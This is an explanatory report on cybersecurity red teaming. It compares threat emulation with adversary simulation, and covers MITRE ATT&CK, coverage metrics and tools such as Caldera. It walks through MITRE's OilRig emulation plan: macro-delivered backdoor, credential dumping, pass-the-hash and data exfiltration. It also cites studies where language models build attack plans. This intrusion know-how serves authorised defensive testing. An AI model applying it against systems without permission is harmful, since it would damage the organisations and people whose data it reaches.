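# Threat emulation and adversary simulation in red teaming

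## Red teams, defenders and catalogues of attack techniques

Red teaming means attacking an organisation's computer systems, with its management's permission, to test how well the organisation can defend them. The people who carry out the attack are the red team. They work in two main ways. In threat emulation, they repeat what a known group of attackers has done. In adversary simulation, they receive a goal, such as reaching a bank's payment system, and find their own way to it. Practitioners disagree about how much each kind of test reveals, particularly about whether only adversary simulation shows if defenders would notice an unexpected attack.

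### Who takes part

The red team's opponent is the blue team, the people who monitor and defend the organisation's systems. In larger organisations they usually work in a security operations centre (SOC), which watches for signs of intrusion around the clock. A small control group inside the organisation knows that a test is running and can stop it. Many practitioners call this group the "white team", while EU rules use "control team". Tests under financial regulators add two more parties. The ECB's *What is TIBER-EU?* lists these as a threat intelligence provider, which researches the likely attackers, and a team from the supervising authority.

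Most red-team exercises are no-notice tests, meaning that the blue team has no warning. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which governs compulsory tests at large banks and other financial firms, includes this lack of knowledge in its definition of a blue team. The Commission's reason is that staff who knew about a test would be more alert than on a normal working day, so the result would not reflect their usual performance. Microsoft, which employs separate full-time red and blue teams for its cloud services, also doesn't tell its defenders when or how an attack will come, and expects them to treat every intrusion as real.

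This secrecy makes a control group necessary. The tests run on live systems, where the red team might crash something or lose data. A blue team that believes the attack is real can also do damage, for instance by disconnecting a service that customers depend on. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a guide to the equivalent British tests, therefore asks firms to pick the control group from senior people at the top of the chain through which staff escalate security incidents. An escalated alarm then reaches someone who knows about the test before it goes too far.

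Under the Commission's rules, the control group can also help testers who cannot advance on their own by giving them a "leg-up", a piece of information or a working account that lets them continue to the next stage. This is sensible when the test has a fixed end date, but it changes what the result means, because a red team that got in with an account it was given has not shown how hard it is to get in.

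### Red-team exercises and penetration tests

Penetration testers try to break into an agreed set of systems and report every flaw they managed to exploit, whether or not anyone noticed them. *How We Think about Red Teaming* (2026), by SpecterOps, a security firm that sells both penetration tests and red team exercises, distinguishes the two by evasion. The firm's penetration testers make no effort to hide, because hiding takes time they could spend finding flaws, while its red teams hide from defenders who do not know they are coming. Suppose that an old server still accepts the manufacturer's default password. A penetration tester records this and moves on to the next server, whereas a red team logs in with the password, and the client learns whether anybody in the SOC saw the login and responded.

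According to the European Commission, conventional penetration tests often examine a single system in isolation, whereas a red-team exercise covers the people, procedures and technology of the whole firm.

An exercise's name does not reliably show whether it is a red team exercise or a penetration test. The Commission calls its compulsory exercises "threat-led penetration testing", and the Bank of England calls the hired attackers a "Penetration Testing service provider", although both describe covert exercises that test the defenders' reaction. SpecterOps complains of vendors who do the opposite and use "red team" as another name for a penetration test. Classifying an exercise depends on what the blue team knew beforehand and whether the attackers tried to stay hidden.

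Two common variants are assumed breach and purple teaming. In an assumed breach, the organisation gives the red team a foothold inside its systems at the start. SpecterOps argues that breaking in can take up much of an engagement without showing what would happen afterwards. However, this kind of test does not assess the outer defences. In purple teaming, the red and blue teams work together openly to improve detection, often after a covert phase. CISA (2024), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, describes this sequence in an exercise at a federal organisation, where its red team first attacked and then reviewed its findings with the network defenders and system administrators.

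### How defenders notice an attack, and how they miss one

Detection involves several steps, some automated and some done by people. Computers and network devices write logs of events such as logins, program starts and connections. Many organisations also install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records activity on each laptop and server in more detail. Rules or statistical models check these records and raise an alert when something matches a suspicious pattern. In a step called triage, an analyst decides whether to dismiss the alert or investigate it. If the evidence supports the alert, someone declares an incident. The defenders then work out how far the intruder has got and contain the attack by disconnecting machines or disabling accounts. Microsoft describes nearly the same sequence for its own blue team, from gathering evidence to evicting the intruder and recovering.

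The chain can break at any link, including the first, when no sensor covers the place where the intruder is working. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* reports that, in a red-team assessment of a US critical infrastructure organisation, the defenders had relied too heavily on EDR software on individual machines and had too little protection at the network layer. Few other controls were in place to catch activity that the EDR software missed.

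A rule that detects one tool can miss another that does the same job. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, give the example of ipconfig.exe, a Windows program that prints a computer's network settings. Intruders run it to learn where they are on a network. A defender can write a rule for ipconfig.exe, but it will miss an intruder who gets the same settings through PowerShell, the Windows scripting tool. Raising an alert on every such command would overwhelm analysts, because support staff also run ipconfig.exe for legitimate reasons. Strom and colleagues think it may be enough to log such commands so that an analyst can look them up later.

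In a September 2025 advisory on a breach at a US federal agency, CISA reported that nobody was continuously reviewing the alerts from the agency's EDR software. The agency had also never exercised its incident response plan, and people who have not practised a response can lose time even after they recognise an attack. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, some of the agency's public-facing systems also lacked endpoint protection. Better detection rules would not have fixed these gaps in endpoint coverage, alert review and response.

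Coverage is the share of tested techniques that the defenders detected, but "detected" can mean several things. Strom and colleagues point out that organisations have to decide for themselves whether stored data is enough for a technique to count, or whether there must be an alert. For the same test, counting log entries gives a percentage at least as high as counting alerts, and usually higher than counting attacks that a person recognised. This report uses the strictest definition, under which defenders have detected an attack only when they recognise it as an attack, so an unread alert does not count.

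### Tactics, techniques and procedures

Security specialists describe what attackers do at three levels: tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). The usual reference is MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by MITRE, a federally funded US research organisation.

An intruder who controls one Windows computer and wants to reach others might try to get login credentials. That immediate aim is the tactic. The technique is the general method, and MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of "credential dumping", which means copying credentials from where the operating system stores them. ATT&CK divides many techniques into sub-techniques, one of which is reading the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins. The procedure is the exact way a particular attacker did it, for instance by using PowerShell to inject code into LSASS and scrape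 the credentials from its memory.

The catalogue's lower levels hold more variety. Strom and colleagues observe that tactics stay fairly constant because attackers' goals seldom change, but nobody can know every procedure in advance. In *MITRE ATT&CK*, a survey of research on the catalogue, Al-Sada, Sadighian and Oligeri (2023) illustrate this variety with WannaCry, ransomware that spread around the world in 2017. They divide its behaviour into 8 tactics and 16 techniques, including exploiting remote services to spread to other machines, encrypting the victim's data and blocking its recovery. WannaCry also encrypted its communications with its operators, and the catalogue already listed 55 procedures for the sub-technique it used.

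If a red team tries one of those 55 procedures and gets caught, the defenders may still miss the other 54. The result probably carries over if the defenders' rule matches something that all the variants have in common, but not if it matches a detail of that one procedure, such as the name of a tool. A report that the defenders "detected the technique" doesn't show which kind of rule they used, so Strom and colleagues want anyone who claims coverage to be able to explain which procedures they cover.

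### How MITRE compiles ATT&CK

ATT&CK grew out of FMX, a research programme that MITRE ran from 2010 on a heavily monitored part of its own corporate network. MITRE staged attacks there to study how to detect intruders who had already got in. In Help Net Security's *MITRE ATT&CK project leader on why the framework remains vital* (2023), the project's leader recalled that during a 2013 exercise the white team noticed that the red team was not behaving like real attackers, but had no common vocabulary in which to ask for something different. The white team turned to records of actual attacks, and the exercise ended with a spreadsheet of intrusion techniques. According to Strom and colleagues, the programme's main measure of success was "How well are we doing at detecting documented adversary behavior?", which covers only behaviour that has already been recorded.

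MITRE released the catalogue to the public in May 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. The version of October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques under 15 tactics in its largest part, which covers company networks and cloud services, and it links them to 178 named groups of attackers. (MITRE keeps a separate catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems.)

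The entries come mainly from public reports of real intrusions, many of them by security companies. When MITRE's staff list a technique under a group, they must cite a public source that explains how the group used it, and they accept no leaked or classified material. This makes the catalogue easy to check. An attack can therefore appear only after somebody discovers it, somebody publishes an account of it, and MITRE writes it up for one of its two yearly updates. Strom and colleagues write that the vast majority of incidents that defenders discover stay unpublished, and that reports of persistent attackers on Linux and Mac systems are scarcer than those on Windows.

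Recent releases illustrate the delay between attacks and their entry in the catalogue. SCYTHE, a company that sells attack-testing software, notes in its summary that the April 2026 version added a set of destructive attacks on Poland from 2025. That entry therefore appeared at least three months after the attacks. The October version added attacks on US water utilities and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

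ATT&CK otherwise records techniques that attackers have already used, but MITRE also includes some from published offensive research, in which security specialists look for new ways to attack, on the grounds that real attackers tend to adopt such methods quickly. A few entries may therefore describe techniques not yet seen in a known intrusion. These techniques are still public, so the catalogue will not include methods that attackers have kept private.

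Defenders and red teams both read the ATT&CK catalogue. MITRE strengthened its guidance for defenders in October 2025 by adding "detection strategies", which set out how to look for particular techniques (SecurityWeek, *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS*, 2025). Strom and colleagues warn against treating the catalogue as a checklist and call coverage of every technique unrealistic. An organisation can still prepare for many of the techniques, so a red team that draws its methods from ATT&CK is using material the blue team has had the chance to study.

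### The two kinds of test

From here on, threat emulation means a test in which the red team repeats the documented TTPs of a known attacker. Many practitioners call this adversary emulation. Adversary simulation means a test in which the red team pursues a goal as a realistic attacker would, choosing its own methods and changing them when they fail. Some firms and authorities, however, swap the two terms or treat them as synonyms, and Microsoft describes a single automated tool with predefined attacks as both "attack simulation" and "attack emulation" within a few lines.

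## Threat emulation: repeating what a known attacker does

In threat emulation, the red team works from a written plan that sets out, command by command, how a particular group of attackers breaks into an organisation and what it does there. MITRE published its first emulation plan in 2017, for a group known as APT3. In 2020 the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a non-profit research centre affiliated with MITRE, opened a free public collection of plans called the *Adversary Emulation Library*. It contains 11 full plans, each following one named group from its first access to final goal, and 12 "micro" plans for behaviour that many groups share, such as clearing logs.

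### Choosing an attacker and extracting its techniques

MITRE's *Getting Started with ATT&CK* (2021), a guide for security teams, divides an emulation into five steps: gather intelligence about an attacker, extract its techniques, arrange them in order, work out how to perform each one, and carry out the attack. The guide's example is a group called OilRig, for which the library has a full plan.

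The choice of attacker depends on who is likely to target the organisation. Staff of ATT&CK Evaluations, MITRE's programme for testing security products, wrote the OilRig plan. According to the programme's accompanying overview, *OilRig*, the group's operations align with the aims of the Iranian government, and it has attacked financial, government, energy, chemical and telecommunications organisations since at least 2014. An energy company would therefore have good reason to pick OilRig, while a retailer might do better with FIN6, a criminal group that steals payment card data from shops and is covered in the same library.

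Analysts then read the public reports on the group and any intelligence the organisation has collected itself, and match each action to an ATT&CK technique. Sometimes a single search of the ATT&CK website is enough to find a match. The MITRE guide's example is "whoami", a command that prints the name of the current user. Searching for it suggests two techniques, one for finding out who uses the system and one for working through the command line. The same command can therefore count as one technique or two, which affects any percentage later calculated from the list.

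The red team also compares the attacker's techniques with what its own tools can do. In the guide, MITRE compares OilRig's techniques with those of Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack tool. The red team can start with the techniques the two share, and needs other commands or scripts for those that only OilRig uses. MITRE recommends this comparison because red teams tend to have favourite methods that reliably work, and may not know how far these overlap with those of the attackers who worry their client.

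### The OilRig plan, step by step

ATT&CK Evaluations' *Operations Flow* sets out the finished plan in ten steps. The red team moves through an administrator's workstation, a mail server, and a database server that holds confidential data about critical infrastructure.

The attack begins when the workstation's user, called Gosta in the plan, opens a Word document and enables its macros, small programs embedded in the file. The macros install SideTwist, a backdoor that lets the red team control the machine. SideTwist reads commands that the red team has hidden in the source code of a dummy web page called NotFlickr (step 1). It then runs ordinary Windows commands, and the red team learns from their output that Gosta belongs to the group that administers the mail server (step 2). A password-stealing tool called VALUEVAULT extracts Gosta's password in plain text (step 3).

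The red team uses Gosta's credentials to copy TwoFace to the mail server (step 4). TwoFace is a web shell, a page planted on a server that lets an attacker run commands there. The red team uses it to find an open connection to the database server (step 5) and to download Mimikatz, a widely available program that dumps credentials. The dumped credentials include those of Tous, a database administrator (step 6). The red team opens a remote desktop session on the mail server through a tunnel (step 7). It then gets into the database server with Tous's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that Windows accepts in place of the password (step 8). There a second backdoor, RDAT, cuts the database backups into 20,000-byte pieces, hides them in image files and emails them to a mailbox that the attackers control (step 9). The red team then deletes its files and logs out (step 10).

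Turning "OilRig uses a web shell" into something a person can run takes further work. Planners following MITRE's guide ask how the group used each technique, whether it varied the technique to suit the victim's systems, and which tools could reproduce it. The OilRig plan includes source code for imitations of the group's own malware and uses Mimikatz and two other existing programs directly. *Introducing the all-new Adversary Emulation Plan Library* (Baker and Carver, 2020) explains that the planners try to reproduce the attacker's behaviour closely enough for the defenders' sensors to record the right kind of data, rather than copy it exactly.

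A team can run the whole plan or perform its steps as separate tests. Separate tests are useful when a defence stops the attack early. If antivirus software deletes SideTwist in step 1 of a full run, the red team doesn't learn whether the defenders would have detected the other nine steps. Testers can also switch off blocking in advance. Red Canary, a security company that MITRE tested with the OilRig plan, reports that MITRE configured the environment to let the attack run unhindered because it wanted to test detection rather than prevention.

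Red Canary also did not know in advance which attacker MITRE would imitate. However, MITRE's guide advises red teams to work closely with the blue team so that both understand where the gaps are and why. A threat emulation can therefore be a no-notice test or a purple team exercise, and the red team follows the plan in both cases.

### Recording the results and calculating coverage

For each technique, the testers record what the defences did. MITRE's guide suggests three categories for a team assessing its own defences: an existing rule would probably detect the technique, the team collects the right data but has no rule, or the team doesn't collect the data. In a live test, there is a fourth possible outcome, which is that the defences blocked the technique. The table applies these four outcomes to step 4 of the OilRig plan, in which the red team puts TwoFace on the mail server.

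| Outcome | What happens to the web shell | What the defenders should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Security software deletes the file before it can run | Find out whether anyone noticed the block and investigated |
| Alerted | A rule matches and sends an alert to the SOC | Find out whether an analyst recognised the attack |
| Only logged | The server records the new file, but no rule matches | Write a rule |
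| Unseen | No sensor records the file | Add a sensor or collect more logs |

Coverage is then a simple fraction:

coverage = techniques detected ÷ techniques tested

In an invented example, a company's red team runs 40 techniques from an emulation plan, and the blue team recognises 36 of them as attacks. Coverage is 36 ÷ 40, or 90%. Of the four the blue team missed, three left log entries that matched no rule and one left no trace. A blocked technique counts as recognised only if someone in the blue team realised that the block had stopped an attack.

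Microsoft counted more loosely when it reported how its own security software handled the library's FIN6 plan, which has 16 techniques. The software raised alerts for seven of them and recorded the other nine as data. It also stopped processes connected with three of the 16. Microsoft described this as "100% coverage", but counting only alerts gives 44%. The software displayed the recorded activity alongside its alerts, so an analyst who opened an alert might have spotted more than seven techniques. Microsoft doesn't report whether any analyst did, so its figures aren't enough to work out coverage in the strict sense.

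### Uses of threat emulation

The most immediate use is to find rules that are missing or don't work. MITRE's guide describes a security team that has written a rule to detect network share discovery, in which an intruder lists the folders that other computers on the network make available. Someone tests the rule by typing a "net view" command, but no alert appears. The rule is fine, but the computer wasn't exporting its logs correctly, so anyone who had only read through the rules would have wrongly counted this technique as covered.

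After repairing a fault, the blue team can run the same test again. In the invented company, it writes rules for the three techniques that left log entries and installs a sensor for the fourth. If the red team then repeats the same 40 techniques in the same way and the blue team recognises them all, coverage rises from 90% to 100%, and the company can reasonably credit the repairs. This result applies only to those 40 techniques as the red team performed them.

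Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues (2026), in *COHORT*, built a system around this kind of repetition. Their software agents, which use a language model, propose changes to a network's defences, such as new firewall rules, and apply them to a laboratory copy of a company network that runs the real software of commercial firewalls and routers. The system runs a scripted attack before each change and the identical attack afterwards. It scores the change by the difference:

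effectiveness = share of attack steps that succeed before the change − share that succeed after it

If 8 of 10 steps succeed before a change and 5 of 10 succeed after it, the effectiveness is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If the attacker had also switched tools between the two runs, the switch might have caused part of the drop, and it would be impossible to tell from the score how much. Frydman and colleagues say they keep the attacker fixed for this reason, since any difference then comes from the defence.

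Of the 583 changes that the full system tried, 46.7% reduced the attack's success while leaving the network's legitimate connections intact. Keeping those connections matters because blocking all traffic at the firewall would stop many attacks but also stop the company from working. When the researchers combined successful changes one after another, the reduction in successful attack steps levelled off at 52% by the fourth.

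COHORT measures how far an attack gets, not whether anyone notices it, but the argument for using a fixed attacker also applies to coverage. A fixed attacker does not adapt, a limitation Frydman and colleagues acknowledge by excluding attackers who observe the defences and change their plans. A new firewall rule may score well because it stops the script at one point, although a human attacker could look for a way around it.

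Repeatable attacks also let testers compare security products, which is the purpose of ATT&CK Evaluations. Zilberman, Puzis and colleagues (2020) surveyed 11 free emulation tools in *SoK* and pointed out that red teams working by hand are expensive and cannot repeat an assessment exactly. They also warned that some emulation tools run only after the tester has switched off the antivirus software, so these tools cannot help buyers choose between antivirus products.

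Raphael Mudge, the creator of Cobalt Strike, instead values emulation because it lets analysts practise linking an incident to a known group. In "The Threat Emulation Problem", a post on the Cobalt Strike blog, he calls an ordinary red team a "representative actor". It may be about as skilled as the attackers its client faces, but it uses its own methods. It can exercise much of the client's security process, but it gives analysts little of this practice because they can't find outside intelligence about it. If the red team emulates a real group, the analysts can look up what others have learned about that group, use it to guide their response, and perhaps share their own findings.

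In an emulation of OilRig, for instance, an analyst might find the commands hidden in the source code of the NotFlickr page and connect them with published reports on SideTwist. The analyst would learn from further reading that OilRig also uses a web shell called TwoFace, and could search the company's servers for it before the red team reached the database.

Threat emulation works only if the red team leaves convincing traces. The "problem" in Mudge's title is making an analyst believe that the real group is behind the incident. A red team can use the group's actual malware when it is available. Alternatively, it can use Cobalt Strike, whose Malleable C2 feature makes the tool's own payload produce indicators similar to those of the malware it imitates.

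Mudge's purpose requires closer imitation than some plans provide. MITRE's *Adversary Emulation Plans*, which introduces the APT3 plan, gives red teams some freedom to produce the same behaviour with other commands and tools. MITRE wants defenders to detect the behaviour itself rather than a particular program, so a substitute tool is adequate, perhaps even preferable. But an analyst trying to identify APT3 would have much less evidence if the red team used a substitute tool.

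### Tools that automate emulation

Atomic Red Team is a library of small tests maintained by Red Canary, most of which perform a single technique. The "net view" test above is one of them. The tester looks up the technique, copies the command, fills in details such as the name of a computer, and runs it. Red Canary's *Atomic Red Team* gives the main objective as checking whether monitoring produces data that helps to identify an attacker's behaviour. A defender with no red team can run one of these tests in minutes. But because each test is run separately, it cannot show whether an analyst would connect several small events into one intrusion.

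Caldera runs techniques in sequence. MITRE developed it and in May 2026 announced that it was contributing the project to the Apache Incubator, the Apache Software Foundation's entry programme for open-source projects. Testers install small programs called agents on the target computers. A central server sends each agent its commands, and the agent runs them and returns the output. In Caldera, a command together with its technique is an "ability", and an ordered set of abilities is an "adversary". Once one tester has built an adversary for OilRig, others can rerun it after every change to the defences.

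The output an agent returns shows whether a command ran, but not whether the defenders understood what they saw. Someone still has to compare the list of commands with the blue team's records and ask the analysts how they interpreted each alert.

Writing the plan is slow too. According to Baker and Carver, it involves research, matching actions to ATT&CK, building custom tools, setting up a test network and a final review. In *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) count only 14 attack scenarios that ATT&CK Evaluations published between 2019 and 2025. They built a system in which a language model reads an intelligence report, writes a Caldera plan, runs it and corrects commands that fail. With the best of the four models they tried, preparing a plan took about 3.3 minutes and cost $0.35 in model fees,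 and 84% of the commands ran successfully after corrections. The researchers had turned off security software such as Windows Defender on the test machines, so this figure doesn't measure whether defenders would detect the plans.

### What an emulation plan leaves out

Choi and colleagues also measured what share of the techniques in each report appeared in the plan. They used 11 reports on real intrusions from South Korea's internet security agency. The reports averaged more than 40 pages and included file paths and exact commands, but the plans contained only about 52% of their techniques on average. Some of the missing techniques had been merged with others. For example, one report listed starting a Windows service as a separate technique, while the plan included it in the sequence that created the service. Other techniques were left out entirely, including a web shell and a search for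 passwords stored in files.

Coverage is the share of tested techniques that the blue team detected, so techniques left out of the plan don't affect it. If reports on the invented company's attacker described 80 techniques and the red team ran 40 of them, the blue team's 36 detections would still give 90% coverage, although 36 is only 45% of the techniques in the reports.

People who write plans by hand leave things out as well, sometimes for practical reasons. In the OilRig plan, the red team places the Word document on Gosta's computer in advance and never sends the phishing email, because MITRE wanted to evaluate what happens after the break-in. The plan doesn't test the company's email filter, or whether an employee would report a suspicious message. The real TwoFace has two web shells, and the first installs the second. The planners built only one "due to team constraints", so a rule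 for catching that installation would have nothing to detect.

Plans also fall behind the groups they imitate. The OilRig plan dates from 2022 and combines tools the group had used since at least 2017, 2019 and 2021. According to its overview, OilRig keeps changing its methods to avoid detection. A company that runs the plan today practises against OilRig's methods as outsiders knew them in 2022, and the group may have dropped some of them since.

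Public reports also contain little about how attackers decide what to do next. MITRE acknowledges that many reports focus on how malware works, the initial break-in and the attackers' communications, while few cover how intruders combine techniques or work at the keyboard. To help fill this gap in its early plans, MITRE offered a sample order of steps based on its planners' general red-teaming experience, so a company that follows it is partly testing itself against MITRE's idea of how an attacker would proceed.

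The OilRig plan depends on the red team finding in step 2 that an employee named Gosta can administer the mail server. If he couldn't, real intruders might look for a colleague with more access, try another server or give up. The plan has only one route, so a company with no equivalent account has to create one before the test starts, and it won't learn what OilRig would have done without that account.

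## Adversary simulation: an unscripted attacker with a goal

In an adversary simulation, the red team has a goal and a deadline but no written sequence of attacks, so it wouldn't need an account like Gosta's to continue. The red team lead at the security firm NVISO defines the approach in *What's in a name?* as using whatever TTPs work in the client's environment, regardless of which attackers use them elsewhere.

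### Agreeing the goal and the rules of engagement

The client and the red team begin by agreeing on the goal. TrustedSec's *Measuring the Success of Your Adversary Simulations* warns against a broad goal such as "just get domain admin", which means gaining administrator rights over the accounts and computers on a company's Windows network. With such a goal, the red team may bypass the security control the client wanted to test. For example, a bank that wants to know whether it would catch someone tampering with payments would learn little from a red team that gained administrator rights and stopped before reaching the payment system.

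The client's first idea of the goal may also be wrong. *Attackers Don’t Follow Your Rules* (2022), by the security firm Mandiant, describes a client that had read about attacks on chief executives and wanted a test limited to email access at its main company. Mandiant argued that state-backed attackers would be more interested in the client's research and could also get in through a subsidiary, because the group's networks trusted one another. The goal became access to the client's most important intellectual property.

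The two sides then write the rules of engagement, which set out what the red team may attack, which methods it may use and whom it must call if something breaks. Shank and Nahorney (2026), in *When red teams go off the rails, who's at fault?*, quote a definition that also covers the responsibilities of the owners of the network and its systems. Typical rules allow a red team to show that it could destroy a database, but not to destroy it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a paper on combining AI and cyber red teams, says formal rules promote "mutual accountability". The red team has to stay within the limits, and the client can't complain afterwards about an action it approved.

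Only the control group knows about these arrangements. The blue team carries on with its normal work.

### From the first foothold to the final report

A red team may fail to break in, so a client that mainly wants to test detection needs another way to start the exercise. Evans (2018), in *Offensive testing to make Dropbox (and the world) a safer place*, describes how the file-storage company Dropbox prepared for this when it wanted to measure how well its staff detected and responded to an intruder. If its outside red team, the firm Syndis, found no way in, Dropbox would plant malware on its own systems without telling its detection team. This proved unnecessary because Syndis found flaws in Apple's software, unknown to Apple, that let it run its own code on a Mac whose user visited a particular web page.

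In Mandiant's exercise, the client's email controls and staff training defeated every phishing attempt the red team made in the first few weeks. The team then changed the message slightly and sent it to selected people instead of a wide group. One person visited the red team's website, which gave the team access to a single computer. From there it found passwords in the company's code-sharing system and used them to access several database servers, one of which had no active security software. The team could not have planned to use those passwords because it didn't know they were there.

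Meanwhile, the team also simulated an attack through the supply chain. It took over a system used for exchanging information and found traces of a user from the main network. Together, the two routes gave the team control of the whole internal network. Under the original brief, the exercise would have ended there, but the new goal required the team to go on to the research systems. These needed more than a password, so the team tricked the head of research into giving up a temporary login code as well. It could then simulate the theft of a critical piece of data.

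Mandiant doesn't report how long the later stages took or whether the defenders noticed them. The case therefore illustrates how a red team makes decisions, but not how well the client detected the team's actions. It also mixes simulation with emulation, since the phishing stage borrowed from recorded campaigns by APT29, a state-backed group.

A simulation ends when the red team reaches its goal or runs out of time. An unnoticed red team can deliberately become noisy to see what triggers a reaction. One team did this in the tests of US weapons systems that GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed in 2018. According to Lawfare's *Summary* of the review, the team operated for several weeks and still went undetected. In another test, administrators ignored the intrusion warnings because the warnings were always red.

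Afterwards, the red team discloses everything to the blue team. SpecterOps gives its clients an account of the route it took, a timestamped timeline, and the indicators of compromise, which are traces such as file names and network addresses. The blue team can compare these with its own records to work out which actions its sensors missed and which ones an analyst saw but misread. The drawback for the red team is that the blue team now knows what the red team's tools look like. In an early post for Cobalt Strike, Raphael Mudge warns that an ordinary penetration testing tool is "burned" once its user gives up its indicators.

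### Free choice, no notice and adaptation

An adversary simulation can surprise the blue team because the red team chooses its own methods, attacks without notice, and adapts to the defences. Other tests may have only one of these features.

A red team that chooses its own methods can use one the blue team hasn't prepared for. According to Embrace The Red's *An alternative perspective on the death of manual red teaming*, a red team might exploit a known flaw, discover a new one or get around the system by other means, because only the objective matters. But the red team may still choose an ordinary method. Mandiant's team, for example, dumped credentials with a modified version of Mimikatz, the same program that appears in the OilRig plan. Catching a familiar method doesn't show that the blue team would catch an unfamiliar one, even if the red team chose the method freely. The client therefore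 has to check afterwards whether the blue team already had a rule for what the red team did.

Because staff get no notice, an adversary simulation tests how they behave on an ordinary working day. In 2012, a red team at Facebook used an unpatched flaw to take over an engineer's computer and put its own code on the live website. Staff who examined the code found that it had evaded a rule requiring two developers to handle every change, according to the account quoted by Mangalindan (2013) in *Today in Tech*. They treated the drill as a real incident. An unannounced threat emulation also has this element of surprise, but laboratory exercises lack it because, as Mudge notes, the defenders arrive ready to defend.

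A few months after the Facebook drill, real attackers compromised several engineers' computers, again through an unknown flaw, but did little damage. *Exercise Is Good For You*, by Singer and Friedman, credits the drill. The practice may well have helped, but the two attacks also differed in who carried them out and how, so comparing them can't establish that it did. Surprise is also hard on defenders. *Red Team vs Incident Response*, written by an incident responder, describes red-team exercises as always stressful for the people who respond to them, in a field where burnout is already common.

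An adaptive red team reacts to the defence during the test. Suppose the blue team notices a stolen account and disables it. A scripted attack that depends on the account stops there, and the defenders appear to have won. An adaptive team that has quietly stolen a second account carries on, so the client learns whether anyone looked for other stolen accounts before closing the incident.

The drawback is that nobody can repeat the test exactly, whereas Frydman and colleagues could rerun their scripted attack. If an adaptive red team returns after a year and takes twice as long to reach its goal, the client's repairs may have slowed it down, or the team may have started with a worse plan.

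### The representative actor

In this kind of test, the red team plays what Mudge called a "representative actor" in a later post for Cobalt Strike. The team matches likely attackers in skill but not in method. A retailer's red team wouldn't need to use the tools of FIN6, a group that steals payment card data, but it should be capable of attacks about as difficult as FIN6's.

A red team that is too weak reassures its client without good reason. In its report for the 2018 fiscal year, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, found a gap between the military's red teams and the most advanced attackers. It warned that assessments without a fully representative attacker could leave commanders and network owners with "a false sense of confidence". The red teams also had too little time to prepare the attacks typical of the adversary they were playing. A red team that is far too strong, by contrast,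 may lead its client to spend money on stopping attacks that nobody else is likely to attempt.

It is hard to check whether the levels match, because ATT&CK lists techniques that a group has used, and the group may be capable of harder attacks than it has needed so far. Dropbox had unusually good evidence of a match in one skill, developing exploits for unknown flaws. Evans writes that the company expected some of its attackers to have this skill, and Syndis showed that it had it too. Syndis afterwards praised Dropbox's "admirable monitoring, detection, and incident response". The praise is encouraging, but it comes from a contractor and is reported by its client, and Evans gives no detection times.

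Some red teams also have methods that the public hasn't seen. Doomsday Vault, a practitioner's security blog, claims that published techniques are mostly at least a year old because companies that invest in research keep the newer ones private. It gives no data, but red teams have an obvious reason for secrecy if disclosure ruins their tools. A red team with private methods can confront defenders with techniques that are missing from ATT&CK. Real attackers have private methods too, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same.

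### Limits on realism

Unlike a criminal, a red team cannot threaten employees or break into a supplier that never agreed to a test, and it has to avoid causing harm even inside its client's network. Incident data from Expel, the security monitoring company Shank and Nahorney write for, shows that on laptops, servers and other endpoints, real attackers stole data and set up ways to keep their access, such as scheduled tasks. Neither activity appeared in the red-team incidents, and Shank and Nahorney suspect that rules of engagement are part of the reason. A client can get around some of these restrictions, for instance by creating fake customer records for the red team to steal.

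Time is another limit. A test may last only weeks, while a spy can remain in a network for months or years. Cobalt Strike's early post says a useful full-scope assessment is expensive and needs "ample time", and the weapons testers whose work GAO reviewed also had limited time and resources. CISA tries to reduce the problem by starting its exercises with what it calls a "no-notice, long-term simulation". Automation doesn't necessarily help. Bitdefender's *What Modern Red Team Scope Tests Now* asks whether defences that withstand an attack at machine speed would also stop someone who spreads the work over weeks to make it look like normal use.

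Many criminals work faster. *What is red teaming?*, by Anderson, Holdsworth and Kosinski, cites IBM figures showing that the time it took to carry out a ransomware attack fell from 68 days in 2019 to less than four in 2023. A test of several weeks is long enough to represent that kind of attacker.

A blue team that often meets the same red team will also learn its habits. Mudge had supported the same exercises repeatedly since 2011 and found that returning defenders who took the debriefings seriously improved until he struggled to challenge them. BloombergQuint's *The Pentagon’s Cybersecurity Is Falling Behind* similarly reports that four years of Pentagon exercise records showed defenders getting better at detecting red teams. In the 2018 fiscal year, red teams also needed extra time in more cases.

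These defenders may have become better at catching intruders in general, or only at catching the red teams they knew. A client can partly test this by hiring a different red team of similar skill. If the defenders then detect much less, they had probably learned the earlier teams' habits.

### Florian Roth's criticism and the reply

In November 2019, Florian Roth, an intrusion detection specialist, published a much-discussed post, "The Problems with Today's Red Teaming". *On Better Red Teaming* (2019), a practitioner's response, summarizes his complaints that red teams follow a single path in depth and neglect breadth, concentrate on getting from one stage of the attack to the next, and don't behave like actual threat groups.

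NVISO's *Thoughts on the recent Red Team debate* (2020) expands on the first complaint. A red team that reaches its goal has proved only that its own custom path works. That path often leaves out the techniques a real attacker would most likely use, so blocking it removes only a small part of the client's exposure. Roth wanted red teams to study the tools of well-known groups and to vary how clumsy they are. He also wanted realistic goals, since no threat group's aim is to take over a company's top-level domain.

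More recent evidence supports part of this. Shank and Nahorney compared red-team incidents with real attacks among the alerts that reached Expel's security operations centre. In cloud systems, only red teams tried to move from one machine to another. On endpoints, red teams went after credentials 17 percentage points more often than real attackers did, while real attackers put more effort into evading defences, by 13 points.

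The comparison includes only activity that raised an alert, so it misses the stealthiest red teams and intruders. The real attacks also include common malware and cryptocurrency mining by opportunists, whereas a red team usually imitates an attacker who chose this particular victim. A red team that differs from the average attacker may therefore still resemble the one its client fears.

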